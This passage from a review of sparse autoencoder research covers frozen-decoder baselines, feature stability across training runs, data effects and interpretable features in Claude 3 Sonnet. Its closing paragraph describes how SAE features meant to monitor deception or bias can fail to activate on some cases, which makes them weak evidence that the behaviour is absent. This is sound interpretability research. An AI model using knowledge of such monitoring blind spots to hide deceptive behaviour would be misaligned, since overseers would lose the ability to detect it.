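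The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 columns, trained on 500 million tokens of text from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
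|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of soft-frozen features with an accuracy of 0.88, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained features. Across three layers of two language models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, but had significantly better probing results in only 21 and better editing results in 20.

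Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may train lazily, as networks in the kernel regime do, by making small adjustments to random directions. In one run, after 5% of training, the SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder columns were still near their starting directions. But the column directions were measured only over the first tenth of training, so the columns' final directions are unknown.

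The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because each column can turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction (a cosine of 0.8). For any given feature, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that column 37 degrees toward the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that researchers often require for a match. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the features. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it does clearly worse at reconstruction and editing but nearly as well at probing.

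These results show that an SAE can score well on benchmarks without accurate feature directions, but not that fully trained SAEs lack such directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

A more direct test of lazy training would vary the scale of the starting weights, as the experiments on diagonal networks do. If the decoder columns have a fixed length, only the encoder's starting scale can vary. Neither such a test nor a reply to the paper seems to have appeared.

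### Agreement between runs

Another way to test whether an SAE has found features of the network is to train it again. The table compares several studies. They all require a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match, but their other criteria differ.

| Study | Language model | Difference between runs | Matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | random seed | 75% on average |
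| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia-70M | random seed | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia-70M | random seed | 3% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | random seed | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 or 500 million tokens | 29% |

The 75% average combines two groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and found that many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. Descriptions of the stable features referred to phrases more often, while those of the unstable features referred more often to fragments of words. The researchers partly avoided the instability by collecting features from several runs and using the ones that recurred most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

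In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that fewer features were stable across training runs when more were active per token. They trained three TopK SAEs per sparsity setting, each with 8,192 columns on a layer of 512 neurons, and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256.

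The recovery limits from the previous section may explain part of this drop. In a random dictionary of this size, non-negative ℓ1 minimisation would need about 350, 600 and 990 neurons respectively, but the layer has only 512. With 256 active features, many different codes can therefore fit the same activation. Agreement is still high with 128 active features, however, so this limit is not a sharp boundary for learning the dictionary.

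Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred across runs more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected. Matched features were also active on the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches are not just geometric coincidences. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably increased the agreement between them.

The amount of data affects agreement much more than it affects reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million.

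Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it, if training reaches the optimum and every optimal SAE has the same features. The second assumption is identifiability, which dictionary learning already requires.

In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. A feature's position is arbitrary, so this suggests that the runs began from the same random weights and that those weights still influenced the result. Agreement could be lower between runs that differ in both seed and amount of data.

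### Features that people can use

The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from features whose meaning researchers have tested on new inputs and by intervention. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million columns on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 language model. Fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

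One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to neuroscience, security vulnerabilities in code or sarcasm, and many respond to the same concept in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues changed the strengths of features, the model's output changed in ways that matched their interpretations of those features. A wrong interpretation would be unlikely to predict both which images activate a feature and how strengthening it changes the output.

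Templeton and colleagues chose their detailed examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so the examples are not representative. In their largest sparse autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They also caution that finding a feature for deception does not mean the model deceives anyone, since a model can represent lies without telling them.

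Evidence is mixed on whether SAEs are better than simpler tools. Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. Arad and colleagues (2025), cited by Dorrell, found that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features.

A feature is adequate for steering if changing it has the intended effect, even if another training run would have divided the concept differently. Monitoring is more demanding because the feature must activate reliably when the behaviour occurs. Chanin and colleagues warn that a feature that seems to track deception or bias may fail to activate on some cases because more specific features have absorbed them. The inactivity of such a feature is therefore only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.
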